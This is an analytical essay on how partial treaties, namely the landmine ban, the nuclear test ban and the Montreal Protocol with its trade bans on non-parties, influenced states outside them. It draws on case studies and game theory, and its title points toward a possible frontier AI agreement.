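# How partial arms and environmental treaties changed the conduct of states outside them, and whether an AI agreement could

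## The three treaties and the states that stayed outside them

States choose which treaties they accept, so most agreements on weapons or pollution are missing some states, often those with the most to give up. An agreement is partial when some of the states whose conduct decides its success have not accepted it. Three partial agreements seem to have influenced states outside them: the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines; the 1996 ban on nuclear test explosions, which has never taken legal effect; and the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, in the years before every state joined it. An agreement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) would probably start out partial too, and the older treaties are some guide to how it might fare.

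A *party* is a state that has consented to a treaty's obligations, by ratifying a treaty it has signed or acceding to one it has not signed. A *signatory* has signed but not ratified. A *non-party* is any state that has not consented, including a signatory, and a *holdout* is a non-party whose conduct affects whether the treaty achieves its aim. The Marshall Islands signed the landmine ban in 1997 but ratified it only in 2025. It was a non-party until then, but never a holdout, because its policy on mines did not affect anyone's safety.

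### What the treaties require and who belongs

The landmine treaty, or Ottawa Convention, opened for signature on 3 December 1997 and became legally binding on its parties on 1 March 1999. It forbids them to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person comes near or touches them. The ban does not cover mines that a soldier sets off by remote control or mines meant for vehicles. Each party has four years to destroy its stockpile and ten years to clear its mined land, though the other parties can extend the deadline for clearance. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, notes that the treaty created no verification body and no penalties.

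In November 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026), a co-founder of the campaign to ban landmines, counted 162 parties to the mine ban treaty, or four fifths of the world's states. A year earlier the campaign's annual survey, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), had counted 166 parties and 31 states outside. Five European parties have since left and Lebanon has joined, which leaves 35 states outside, a figure also given in Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Those 35 include China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia and the United States, several of which have some of the world's largest armies.

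The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has even more members but is in a weaker legal position. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and it opened for signature two weeks later. Under Article I, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), each party agrees not to carry out any nuclear explosion, to prevent any at places under its control, and to take no part in anyone else's. As of July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026), a notice from the CTBTO, the Vienna organisation preparing for the treaty's operation.

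That would be enough for most treaties, but this one takes effect only 180 days after 44 particular states have all ratified it. They are called *Annex 2 states* because the treaty's second annex lists them. The negotiators chose the states that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, and that had power or research reactors according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each of these states therefore has a veto over the treaty's entry into force. Nine ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* gives each state's status: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed; and Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023.

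The test ban is therefore "partial" in a different sense. The landmine treaty binds 162 states, whereas the test ban's central prohibition does not yet bind any state as treaty law. Its 179 "contracting States" will become parties only when the treaty enters into force, though officials and journalists usually call them parties already.

The Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted on 16 September 1987 and which entered into force on 1 January 1989, was not at first a ban at all. It set limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that manufacturers then put into refrigerators and spray cans, and on halons, which fill fire extinguishers. The original schedule froze CFC consumption at its 1986 level and would have halved it by the late 1990s. Later amendments went much further: in its amended form *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) brings CFC consumption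 to zero from January 1996, with longer deadlines for developing countries. The protocol defines consumption by a sum:

consumption = production + imports − exports

A party could not meet its limit by closing a factory at home and buying the same gas abroad.

Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the protocol, but only about two dozen governments signed it at Montreal, and roughly thirty had ratified it by the time it took effect. Most of these were industrial countries, which then made and used the great majority of the chemicals. The protocol needed only eleven ratifications to enter into force, from countries that together accounted for two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. It did not require any particular state to ratify, so the parties could begin while others waited. The most important holdouts were China and India. Both used little CFC per person but had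 very large populations that were only starting to buy refrigerators, and growth there could have undone much of what the parties cut. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

### What the law asks of a state that has not consented

Under Article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how treaties work, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. Article 35 adds that even where the parties intend to place an obligation on an outside state, the obligation arises only if that state accepts it expressly and in writing. The chapter *Article 34*, in a scholarly commentary on the convention, traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states. If 162 governments could make law for the other 35, those 35 would not be their equals.

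The rule limits what parties may claim from an outsider much more than it limits how they may treat one. Parties to the landmine convention cannot hold Russia in breach of it, because Russia has no obligations under it. But parties to a treaty can refuse to trade with a non-party, offer it money to join, condemn it publicly, or monitor it with instruments on their own soil, as far as their other commitments allow.

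Under Article 18 of the United Nations convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. Nuclear explosions would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of a treaty that bans them, so China and the United States, which have signed but not ratified, have a real but weak duty not to test. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, so the article gives them no such duty. Russia's position is arguable because its signature stands, and lawyers could disagree about whether revoking its ratification made clear that it does not intend to become a party.

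A signatory can also end the duty easily. In 2002 the United States ended its obligations as a signatory of the statute of the International Criminal Court by sending the United Nations a short letter. States that have ratified a treaty have a similar duty until it enters into force, but only if its entry into force is not "unduly delayed", and the test ban has still not entered into force after thirty years.

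A treaty rule can also bind non-parties if it becomes customary international law, which Article 38 leaves open. A rule becomes custom when states generally follow it and do so in the belief that the law requires it. The International Court of Justice set a demanding standard for treaty rules in its 1969 *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment, where it looked for extensive and virtually uniform practice that included the states whose interests the rule specially affects. That last requirement is hard for a partial treaty to meet, because the specially affected states tend to be the ones that stay outside it.

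Neither weapons treaty clearly meets the test for customary international law. States outside the mine ban treaty still lay many mines, so practice is not uniform. Practice on nuclear testing is much closer to uniform. The Korea Times reported that Robert Floyd, the head of the test ban organisation, told the General Assembly in 2026 that states had carried out more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. However, governments do not regard refraining from tests as a legal duty. They describe their halts as moratoria, pauses they may end when they choose. The treaty's supporters accept that description. In a September 2025 declaration, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the ratifying states and other signatories urged all states to keep their moratoria but stressed that these lack the "permanent and legally binding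 effect" of a treaty in force.

Even when a rule becomes customary law, it does not bind a *persistent objector*, a state that objected openly while the rule was forming and has kept objecting since. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts statements of such rules, restated this exception in 2018, though it does not extend to the small class of rules, such as the prohibition of genocide, from which no state may depart. India voted against the test ban treaty in the General Assembly in 1996 and has refused to sign it ever since, so it would have a good claim to be exempt if a customary ban on testing emerged. Because the exception protects the most consistent holdouts, it is one reason to look for a treaty's influence in incentives and politics before looking for it in law.

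### Joining, restraint and indifference

A holdout may eventually join. Lebanon joined the Mine Ban Treaty on 1 May 2026, in the middle of a war. According to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), its government had shown interest since the early 2000s but had always cited the security situation as the obstacle. China and India also joined the Montreal Protocol after initially staying out.

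A state may also stay outside a treaty and still restrain itself. The Arms Control Association says many non-parties comply with the landmine ban in practice, because they refuse to use mines and have promised to destroy their stocks. In 2025 the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor listed 12 non-parties as producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing mines. The other eight, including China, had only declined to rule out future production.

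Such restraint can change with governments. The United States, which has never joined the treaty, gave up producing mines and using them outside the Korean peninsula in 2014, dropped those limits in 2020 and restored them in 2022. It reversed course again in 2025, according to the 2026 edition of the Monitor, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. The same edition cites visual evidence that American forces may have scattered mines from the air in Iran in March 2026. Those were antivehicle mines, which the treaty does not cover, so the episode is limited evidence about American compliance with the ban.

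The treaties have not restrained some of the states outside them. Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since February 2022, and Myanmar's army has used them more in recent years. North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, all after the test ban opened for signature.

### Would they have done it anyway?

Sorting states in this way describes their conduct but doesn't explain it. To show that a treaty influenced a state, one has to show that the state would have acted differently without it. A state may leave a landmine factory idle because it respects the ban, or because it already has enough mines in stock.

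The dates alone give reason to doubt that the treaties caused the restraint, because in each case some of it came first and may have helped to produce the treaty. The United States declared a moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the Ottawa Convention. Moscow and Washington had both stopped nuclear testing before the test ban opened for signature. The preamble of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* notes that some countries and regions had already taken measures against CFC emissions.

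Political scientists have debated this problem mostly as it applies to parties. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) questioned how much it means that states keep most of their treaty promises. They proposed measuring the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States can comply perfectly with a shallow treaty without changing their conduct. If states mostly sign shallow treaties, a high rate of compliance is to be expected and is no evidence that treaties work.

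Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) tested a related suspicion statistically. Beth Simmons had found that governments which accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for ordinary trade were less likely to impose such restrictions. Von Stein modelled the decision to accept the rule together with later conduct, to allow for whatever had made some governments willing to accept it, and most of the apparent effect disappeared. In her interpretation, the commitment *screened* governments by revealing which ones already meant to comply, and did little to *constrain* them. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year with a different method, pairing governments that had accepted the rule with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect. Because of selection, a plain comparison of parties with non-parties is very weak evidence of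 a treaty's effect, though selection does not prove that treaties are powerless.

Human Rights Watch reports that 157 of the 162 parties to the landmine treaty say they hold no stockpile, yet only 94 countries have finished destroying one. The difference suggests that some sixty parties never had mines to destroy. Although joining in wartime was difficult for Lebanon, it had stated in 2009 that it had never produced or exported anti-personnel mines, so the bans on production and export did not require it to stop anything it had been doing.

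For holdouts, the bias is partly reversed. A state usually refuses a treaty because the obligation would require it to give something up, so its compliance is more surprising than a party's and potentially better evidence of the treaty's influence. But some holdouts object to a single clause and would have followed the rest anyway. American policy on mines between 2014 and 2020, for example, made few exceptions other than Korea.

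A case is persuasive evidence of a treaty's influence if a government gave up something it demonstrably still wanted, and if the treaty explains the timing but falling costs, new technology or the end of a conflict do not. The case is stronger if officials recorded the treaty among their reasons at the time. Public statements are less reliable, because a government that has lost interest in a weapon can still take credit for renouncing it.

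## Trade bans against non-parties: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol obliged its parties to stop trading in CFCs and halons with states that had not joined. This rule, a *non-party trade measure*, made staying out expensive and limited *leakage*, the movement of a restricted activity to states outside the agreement. Without it, a company that faced limits at home could have built a factory in a non-party and shipped the chemicals back. Negotiators later disagreed about which purpose had mattered more. Some had mainly wanted to maximise membership, while others saw new members as a side effect of rules meant to stop industry from moving to non-parties.

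### What Article 4 required

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes both the original and the amended rule. The 1987 text, UNEP's *Article 4*, begins by requiring each party to ban imports of controlled substances from non-parties within one year of the protocol's entry into force, which meant by January 1990.

The rule on exports was weaker. From January 1993 developing-country parties could no longer export the chemicals to non-parties, but industrial countries, which made most of them, could continue. To discourage these sales, parties were no longer allowed, from 1993, to subtract exports to non-parties from their consumption figures. A tonne of CFCs sold to a non-party then counted against the seller's own limit, as if it had been used at home. The aim was to give exporting countries a reason to press their customers to join, according to *Experience with the Use of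 Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a review by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies.

Two further paragraphs dealt with goods, where far more money was at stake. According to figures that the OECD quotes, American companies sold about $500 million worth of CFCs in 1987, but goods and services involving CFCs were worth some $28 billion. The parties had three years to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals. Any party that did not object to the list then had a year to ban imports of those products from non-parties. The list, Annex D, took effect in May 1992. It covered vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, aerosols other than medical ones, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers (ingredients for making foam). The parties never drew up lists for chemicals added to the protocol later.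 Those chemicals were due to be phased out before an import ban could start, and the main producers had joined by then.

The boldest provision concerned products made with CFCs but not containing any. Factories used CFCs to clean circuit boards and flash-freeze food, so a ban on such products could have covered a large part of world trade. Article 4 only required the parties to decide within five years whether a ban was feasible, and in 1993 their expert panel on technology and economics advised against it. Laboratories could find traces of the chemicals in some products, but only at great expense, and would find none in others, including electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. The panel concluded that the cost of testing would greatly outweigh the benefit to the ozone layer. The parties accepted this at their meeting in Bangkok that year and asked the panel to review the question from time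 to time.

Article 4 also required parties to discourage the export of technology for making and using the chemicals to non-parties. Parties could not give new subsidies, credits or insurance for exporting equipment that would help a non-party produce the chemicals. Equipment for recycling the chemicals or developing alternatives was exempt.

In London in 1990 the parties tightened the article. The amended version, also published as UNEP's *Article 4*, forbids every party, rich or poor, to export CFCs and halons to non-parties from January 1993. The London amendment also brought carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and ten more CFCs under control, with their own trade bans from August 1993. Under the amendment, a state is a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted. A government that had ratified the original protocol but not the London amendment therefore lost its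 trade with members in the chemicals it added. Each new amendment that controlled more chemicals could put the same pressure on states that were slow to accept it. When the OECD reviewed the bans in 1997, 163 countries had ratified the protocol, but only 116 had ratified the London amendment and 72 the next one, agreed in Copenhagen in 1992.

### Complying from outside

A non-party could escape the bans without joining. Paragraph 8 of Article 4 let parties trade with an outside state if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the protocol's limits and with Article 4, and if it had submitted data to prove this. The 1987 exemption covered only imports from such a state, but the amended version also covers exports to it.

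The parties did use this procedure. The protocol's Implementation Committee, a small group of government representatives, handles compliance problems. Political scientist David Victor reports in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (1996) that the committee examined data from non-parties to determine which of them deserved exemption.

The exemption is compatible with the principle that a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. An outsider had no duty to cut its CFCs, but if it wanted to keep its trade with the parties, it had to follow the protocol almost as fully as a party did. It had to meet the limits, report its figures and comply with Article 4, which meant banning trade with other non-parties.

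An exempt outsider had no vote. The parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already under control by a decision that binds all of them six months later, and the outsider would have had to follow every such decision without taking part in it. Developing countries had even more reason to join, because the protocol's ten-year delay for developing countries applied only to parties, and paragraph 8 required outsiders to meet the main schedule. Most states that were willing to comply were therefore better off joining.

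Taiwan could not join the protocol because it is not a member of the United Nations and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Its authorities followed the protocol's timetable anyway. It is the natural example of an outsider bound in practice, but a weaker example of the exemption, because paragraph 8 applies to a "State" and requires a formal finding by the parties. China, a party from 1991, had strong reason to oppose such a finding, and none of the decisions listed in UNEP's *Restrictions on trade with non-parties* has Taiwan in its title. Taiwan depended heavily on exports, including electronics, and seems to have adjusted to the danger of losing its markets, whether or not the parties ever formally exempted it.

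### Whether trade law allowed the bans

A party that obeyed Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol could in principle violate the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty behind the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article I of the GATT requires a member to treat every other member's goods as well as it treats any country's. Article XI forbids import and export bans, with narrow exceptions. A WTO member outside the Protocol could have complained under both articles if a party refused its CFCs but accepted them from another party.

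The party's defence would have rested on Article XX, which permits measures "necessary" to protect human, animal or plant life or health. It also permits measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources if the country restricts its own production or consumption too. Neither kind of measure may discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail. Parties were phasing out the chemicals at home, which helps meet the condition on domestic restrictions. The exemption in paragraph 8 helps show that the bans are not discriminatory in this sense because, as the OECD points out, it means that they do not depend on treaty membership as such.

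The word "necessary" was a more serious obstacle. Earlier trade panels had refused to call a measure necessary if the country could reasonably have used one that interfered less with trade. A complainant might have argued that paying poor countries to switch was such an alternative.

*Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023), a brief for the advocacy group Center for International Environmental Law, argues that WTO rules do not prevent treaties from including measures like these. It adds that restrictions on non-parties should mirror those between parties, or they may count as discriminatory or protectionist. Article 4 met that standard only loosely. From 1990 parties could not import any CFCs from non-parties, but they kept trading CFCs with each other for years. The best justification for the difference is that only a party's exports came out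 of a limited national total.

The ban on products made with CFCs would have been the hardest to defend. Customs officers would have had to treat two identical radios differently because one maker had cleaned the circuit boards with CFCs and the other had not. In 1991 a GATT panel had ruled against a US ban on tuna caught by methods that killed dolphins. GATT members never adopted the ruling, but it made bans based on production methods look legally risky.

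No government brought a case in the protocol's first decade, so no tribunal tested any of these arguments. In 1996 a WTO committee said that members who were also parties to an environmental treaty should consider using the treaty's own procedures to settle disputes about its trade measures. Mexico objected even to this, because it wanted trade law to stay within the WTO. By 1997 the OECD counted only 24 non-parties, with a combined population of around 120 million, and none of them produced or used the chemicals on a significant scale. The lack of cases is therefore poor evidence that the bans were lawful. It mostly reflects how quickly states joined, and a similar ban by a small group of states against many large traders would probably have led to litigation.

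### From free riding to coordination

The ozone layer protects every country, including those that do nothing for it. A government that gives up CFCs bears the whole cost and receives only a small part of the benefit, so it is tempted to let others act, which economists call free riding. The economist Scott Barrett has argued since the 1990s that the trade bans changed the problem facing governments. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) sets out the general theory.

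Suppose there are ten identical countries. A country that gives up CFCs loses 6, and every country, itself included, gains 1. Each decision to stop gives the group a total gain of 10 against a loss of 6, so all ten should stop. But if *k* of the other nine have stopped, a country that joins them ends up with *k* + 1 − 6, or *k* − 5, while one that stays out gets *k*. Joining leaves a country worse off by 5 whatever the others do, so none joins.

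Now suppose that members cut their trade with non-members, and that each broken trade link costs both sides 1. A country that joins loses its links with the 9 − *k* countries still outside. A country that stays out loses its links with the *k* members:

payoff from joining = (*k* + 1) − 6 − (9 − *k*) = 2*k* − 14

payoff from staying out = *k* − *k* = 0

| Other countries inside (*k*) | Join, no trade ban | Stay out, no trade ban | Join, with trade ban | Stay out, with trade ban |
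|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | −14 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 4 | −6 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

If seven other countries have joined, a country is indifferent between joining and staying out. If eight have joined, it gains 2 by joining, and if nine have, it gains 4. Seven is the *participation threshold*, the number of members above which each remaining state does better by joining. Two outcomes are now stable. In one, nobody joins, because a country that joined alone would lose 14. In the other, all ten join, and each receives 4 and would lose by leaving. Every country prefers the second outcome, but each needs confidence that enough others will join. This is a coordination problem, and governments are generally better at solving those than at resisting the temptation to free ride.

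The trade ban is wasteful if the threat of it fails to make countries join. Suppose four countries join and the other six refuse. Each member gains 4 from the cuts, pays 6 for them and loses six trade links, for a total of −8. Each outsider gains 4 and loses four links, for a total of 0. Together, the ten countries are 32 worse off than with no treaty. Without the trade ban, each member would have lost only 2 and each outsider would have gained 4, leaving the ten countries 16 better off than with no treaty.

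A minimum for entry into force reduces this danger. If the treaty and its trade ban start only when eight countries have ratified, none of the eight ends up worse off than it would have been outside, and the last two gain by joining. The Montreal Protocol had such a minimum, requiring eleven ratifications that covered two thirds of world consumption. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret it as chosen with the participation threshold in mind. It did work that way, but the negotiators may not have chosen it for that reason, since some of them regarded wider membership as a side effect of the bans.

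Barrett and Dannenberg also tested the idea in a laboratory, where groups voted on whether to make cooperation on trade conditional on contributions to a public good. In some groups a single vote imposed the link on everybody, while in others it took effect only with a majority as large as the participation threshold. The groups that needed only one vote tried the link more often but also failed to coordinate more often. The groups that needed a majority did better overall. The experiment supports the case for a minimum, although its players did not have to answer to domestic industries.

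The size of the trade loss also matters. If a country loses 2 units for each broken link instead of 1, joining is worthwhile once six others are members. If it loses half a unit, joining is never worthwhile, even for the last country. A larger penalty also increases the loss for a country that joins early, because it is cut off from everyone still outside. In this example, no penalty is large enough to make joining worthwhile for a country that expects fewer than half of the other nine to be members.

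Trade bans on CFCs and refrigerators cost the first parties fairly little, since they included most of the producers and could trade with one another. Parties to other treaties may not have that advantage. Barrett himself is cautious about extending the method to climate change, where restrictions would have to cover much more trade. He warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that trade restrictions strong enough to matter might lack credibility and legitimacy.

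### South Korea and the order in which states joined

South Korea is the best single case for the bans. Its industry was expanding when it joined in 1992. Domestic factories supplied 36 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it used in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, and the OECD thought it could probably have become self-sufficient. The first estimates of the cost of adapting were much higher than the aid the country could expect. But it had exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, mainly to the United States and Europe, and a ban by the parties on products made with CFCs would have endangered much of that trade.

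The threat that mattered most to South Korea was a ban on products made with CFCs, which the parties never imposed. South Korea joined the year before they decided that such a ban was not feasible. Until that decision, an exporter had to allow for the possibility of a ban. In this case the threat was enough before anyone had established that a ban was feasible, though it probably would not have worked for long on a government that could wait for the expert panel's report.

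South Korea's case meets two of the conditions for good evidence of a treaty's influence, because the government gave up something it still wanted and the treaty helps to explain when. Weighted by the damage each chemical does, its use of CFCs and halons was about 11,500 tonnes in 1986 and 13,100 in 1994, so it had not lost interest in them when it joined. There is less evidence of what Korean officials were thinking at the time. The OECD relied on outside analysts, above all Duncan Brack, whose book *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* appeared in 1996. It also lists other reasons the government may have had for joining, including public concern about the ozone layer, the delay allowed to developing countries, and the prospect of money and technical help. Money turned out to matter little, because South Korea later agreed not to draw on the protocol's fund.

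Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, which also depended on exports, joined in 1989, before the parties had created any fund. That order fits the theory. But most developing countries joined only after the London meeting of 1990, which tightened the trade bans and promised money, so the timing does not show whether the bans or the money persuaded them.

The economist Ulrich Wagner used ratification dates more systematically. In *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* (2016), he models ratification as a game in which every government decides in each period whether to join or wait. The net benefit of membership rises over time for everyone, and it may also depend on which other countries have joined. Ratifications are *strategic complements* if each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest, which speeds up ratification, and *strategic substitutes* if each new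 member gives the rest less reason to join, which slows it down. Barrett's account of the trade bans predicts complements, while ordinary free riding predicts substitutes. Barrett and Dannenberg cite Wagner's results as evidence that ratifications were complements because the trade restriction meant that early adoption by some countries caused others to adopt.

Alarming news about the ozone hole or cheaper substitutes could have led many countries to ratify at about the same time. Wagner's method is better than relying on that timing alone because his model allows for benefits that grow over time. His results still depend on how well this assumption describes events that affected many governments at once, such as the London meeting. The finding that governments followed each other also does not by itself show why they did so, since they may also have copied their neighbours or wanted to share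 in the credit.

*Why cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003), an earlier statistical study, points in a similar direction. It tested whether governments' decisions to ratify depended on one another, and rejected free riding as a motive. This is evidence against the idea that outsiders held off from joining because others were already doing the work. It does not show that trade made the difference, because governments that wanted the treaty for its own sake would not have held off either.

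Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, used World Bank data on the contents of regional trade agreements. They found that countries in more of these agreements ratified the protocol's amendments faster, especially where the agreements had clauses on ozone-depleting substances. They suggest that governments did not want to risk the gains from trade. However, countries that sign many trade agreements may differ from the rest in other ways, and speed in ratifying an amendment is only indirect evidence about the decision to join the protocol itself. Lundberg and colleagues also say that rigorous causal studies of the protocol are scarce.

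### Whether substitutes and self-interest did the work

The main alternative explanation is that giving up CFCs became cheap. In October 1986, almost a year before governments adopted the protocol, DuPont, the major American producer, said that substitutes for the main CFCs might be available in large quantities within five years. On this view, the treaty mostly recorded a change industry was about to make anyway.

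Later events partly support this. Replacing CFCs proved faster and cheaper than companies had predicted, and often required no new chemical. In 1989 DuPont expected products unrelated to fluorocarbons to replace 32 per cent of CFC use by 2000, and in 1993 it expected 49 per cent. Texas Instruments redesigned how it made its electronics so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, which saved more than $300,000 a year. In the ten-country example, if the cost of stopping fell from 6 to less than 1, a country would benefit from stopping even with no trade ban and no other members.

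But DuPont promised alternatives only "given appropriate incentives". CFCs were cheap, and a more expensive substitute would not sell well while customers could still buy as many CFCs as they wanted. Government limits on CFCs created the market for substitutes. DuPont also had reason to want those limits everywhere, because the United States had already banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, and a producer that expected more rules at home would not welcome foreign competitors without any. As the OECD observes, manufacturers could also tell from the trade bans that the chemicals had a limited future. Substitutes were therefore available partly because of the treaty, so their availability cannot be treated simply as a competing cause.

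James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested statistically whether self-interest could explain the cuts in CFC emissions that countries made in the late 1980s, before the treaty required them. The pattern fitted what economists call Nash behaviour, in which each government does what suits it best and takes the conduct of the others as given. Their working paper *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* reports that national income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the differences in how much they cut. These findings fit the suspicion about shallow treaties, which in the case of ozone is that richer countries wanted more protection and promised roughly what they were going to do anyway.

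Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, shows that Murdoch and Sandler had relied largely on imputed emissions, which were estimated from other information because direct reports were missing. These estimates overstated the cuts compared with what countries reported to UNEP. He also argues that the estimation method may itself have produced the neat relationship with national income. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, reply that the figures, from the World Resources Institute, were what policymakers had at the time, so a study of their decisions should use them. This is a fair defence of using the figures to study what governments believed, but a much less convincing one for measuring how far they had really cut emissions before the treaty applied. The claim that the treaty required little depends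 on those real cuts.

Using a different method, Swanson and Mason (2002) found in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* that the protocol did have a real effect. They compared the emissions expected if countries cooperated with those expected if they did not. Their conclusion depends on an estimate of what countries would have done without a treaty, which nobody could observe.

The years before the treaty are also hard to use as a baseline. The protocol measured most cuts against each country's level in 1986, so a country that expected a treaty could gain by producing more beforehand. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, looked for this behaviour in a model with only two players, the United States and the rest of the world, because the data did not allow more. They found evidence that it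 had raised world production of CFCs on balance. If so, the prospect of the treaty made the problem slightly worse at first, and some of the later reductions only removed that extra output.

Murdoch and Sandler could be right about the early cuts without refuting Barrett, because they explain why some countries moved first and he explains why others followed. The ten-country example needs something like their result, because no country will start alone if the cost is 6. If eight countries stop for reasons of their own and apply the trade ban, the last two gain by joining them. Most of the Montreal Protocol's early members were industrial countries with an interest in protecting the ozone layer, and substitutes made their decision easier. The trade bans probably added little to that decision. They better explain why exporters such as South Korea followed, since those countries depended on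 the early members' markets.

### The limits of the bans

The OECD found very few documented cases of producers moving abroad to escape the controls, so the bans also seem to have served their other purpose of preventing relocation. It attributed this partly to wide membership, which left companies few non-parties to move to.

Article 4 offered much less protection against cheating by members. By 1997 smugglers were moving an estimated 20,000 tonnes of the chemicals a year, much of it to service old refrigerators and air conditioners in rich countries. They could pass off new CFCs as recycled ones, which the limits did not cover, or hide them among shipments that were still legal. That year the parties agreed to license imports and exports, but they rejected a proposal to ban trade in the chemicals with members that failed to set up a licensing system. They were evidently less willing to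 restrict trade with each other than with outsiders. The unexpected emissions of CFC-11 that scientists reported in 2018 came largely from China, which had been a party for decades.

The bans were also weak against a country with a large domestic market. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58 per cent between 1988 and 1991, before the ban on products containing CFCs took effect, although Chinese firms that switched to CFC-free technology exported more. Foreign customers were therefore already pushing exporters to switch. But producers could still sell refrigerators to hundreds of millions of households at home, and a government that expected to make its own CFCs did not need to import them. Such a country lost little when the parties stopped trading with it, perhaps too little to ever make joining worthwhile. India and China made their membership conditional on financial help, and the parties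 responded by creating the Multilateral Fund. Once both had joined, the states still outside had few customers or suppliers left, and the trade bans became much harder for them to ignore.

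## Money and extra time: how India and China joined the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 text that India and China refused already contained the trade bans of Article 4. Both governments stayed out until the parties promised, in London in June 1990, to cover developing countries' costs of giving up the chemicals. China then joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. This order suggests that the money did more than the trade bans to persuade them, although the bans had barely begun to apply when the two governments decided.

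### Why they refused the 1987 text

In 1987, industrial countries had less than a quarter of the world's population but used 88 per cent of the CFCs, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010). That is about twenty times as much per person as in the rest of the world. Indian officials concluded that the countries responsible for the damage should pay to stop it.

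Both governments also planned to use far more of the chemicals. By 1989 China had twelve factories making CFCs and India had four. A Chinese environmental official conceded that his country would suffer most from a damaged ozone layer, since a fifth of the world's people lived there. But he called the demand for modernisation "irresistible" and expected China to keep making the chemicals.

Patents were another obstacle, especially for India. The Western companies developing the substitutes did not want to share them, arguing that manufacturers who had paid nothing for the research could copy the new chemicals and undercut them (Los Angeles Times, *Rich-Poor Breach Slows Ozone Accord*, 1990). India feared that it would have to buy the substitutes indefinitely because it could not make them. Some were due to be used for only a few decades, so Indian firms might have had to pay for new technology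 twice. Maneka Gandhi, the environment minister, told industrial countries that if they would not sell the technology, they should change their patent laws (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

### Ten more years, up to a limit

The 1987 text made allowance for poorer countries. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) reprints the rule, Article 5, with its later changes. A party qualifies if it is a developing country and uses less than 0.3 kilograms of the original CFCs and halons per person each year, weighted by the damage each chemical does. It may then delay every cut by ten years. Its use can grow in the meantime, but not above 0.3 kilograms per person. Its cuts then start from its average use in 1995 to 1997 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever is lower.

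The parties also let industrial countries exceed their own production limits, eventually by up to 15 per cent of their baseline, to supply developing countries during the delay. The OECD explains that this was meant to assure supplies without encouraging developing countries to build new plants.

India and China had reason to think the limit unfair. *The road ahead*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, puts consumption of the chemicals in 1986 at 1.16 million tonnes. If industrial countries used 88 per cent of that, they used roughly 0.8 kilograms per person. After halving their use, they would still have had 0.4 kilograms per person, more than Article 5 would ever allow India or China.

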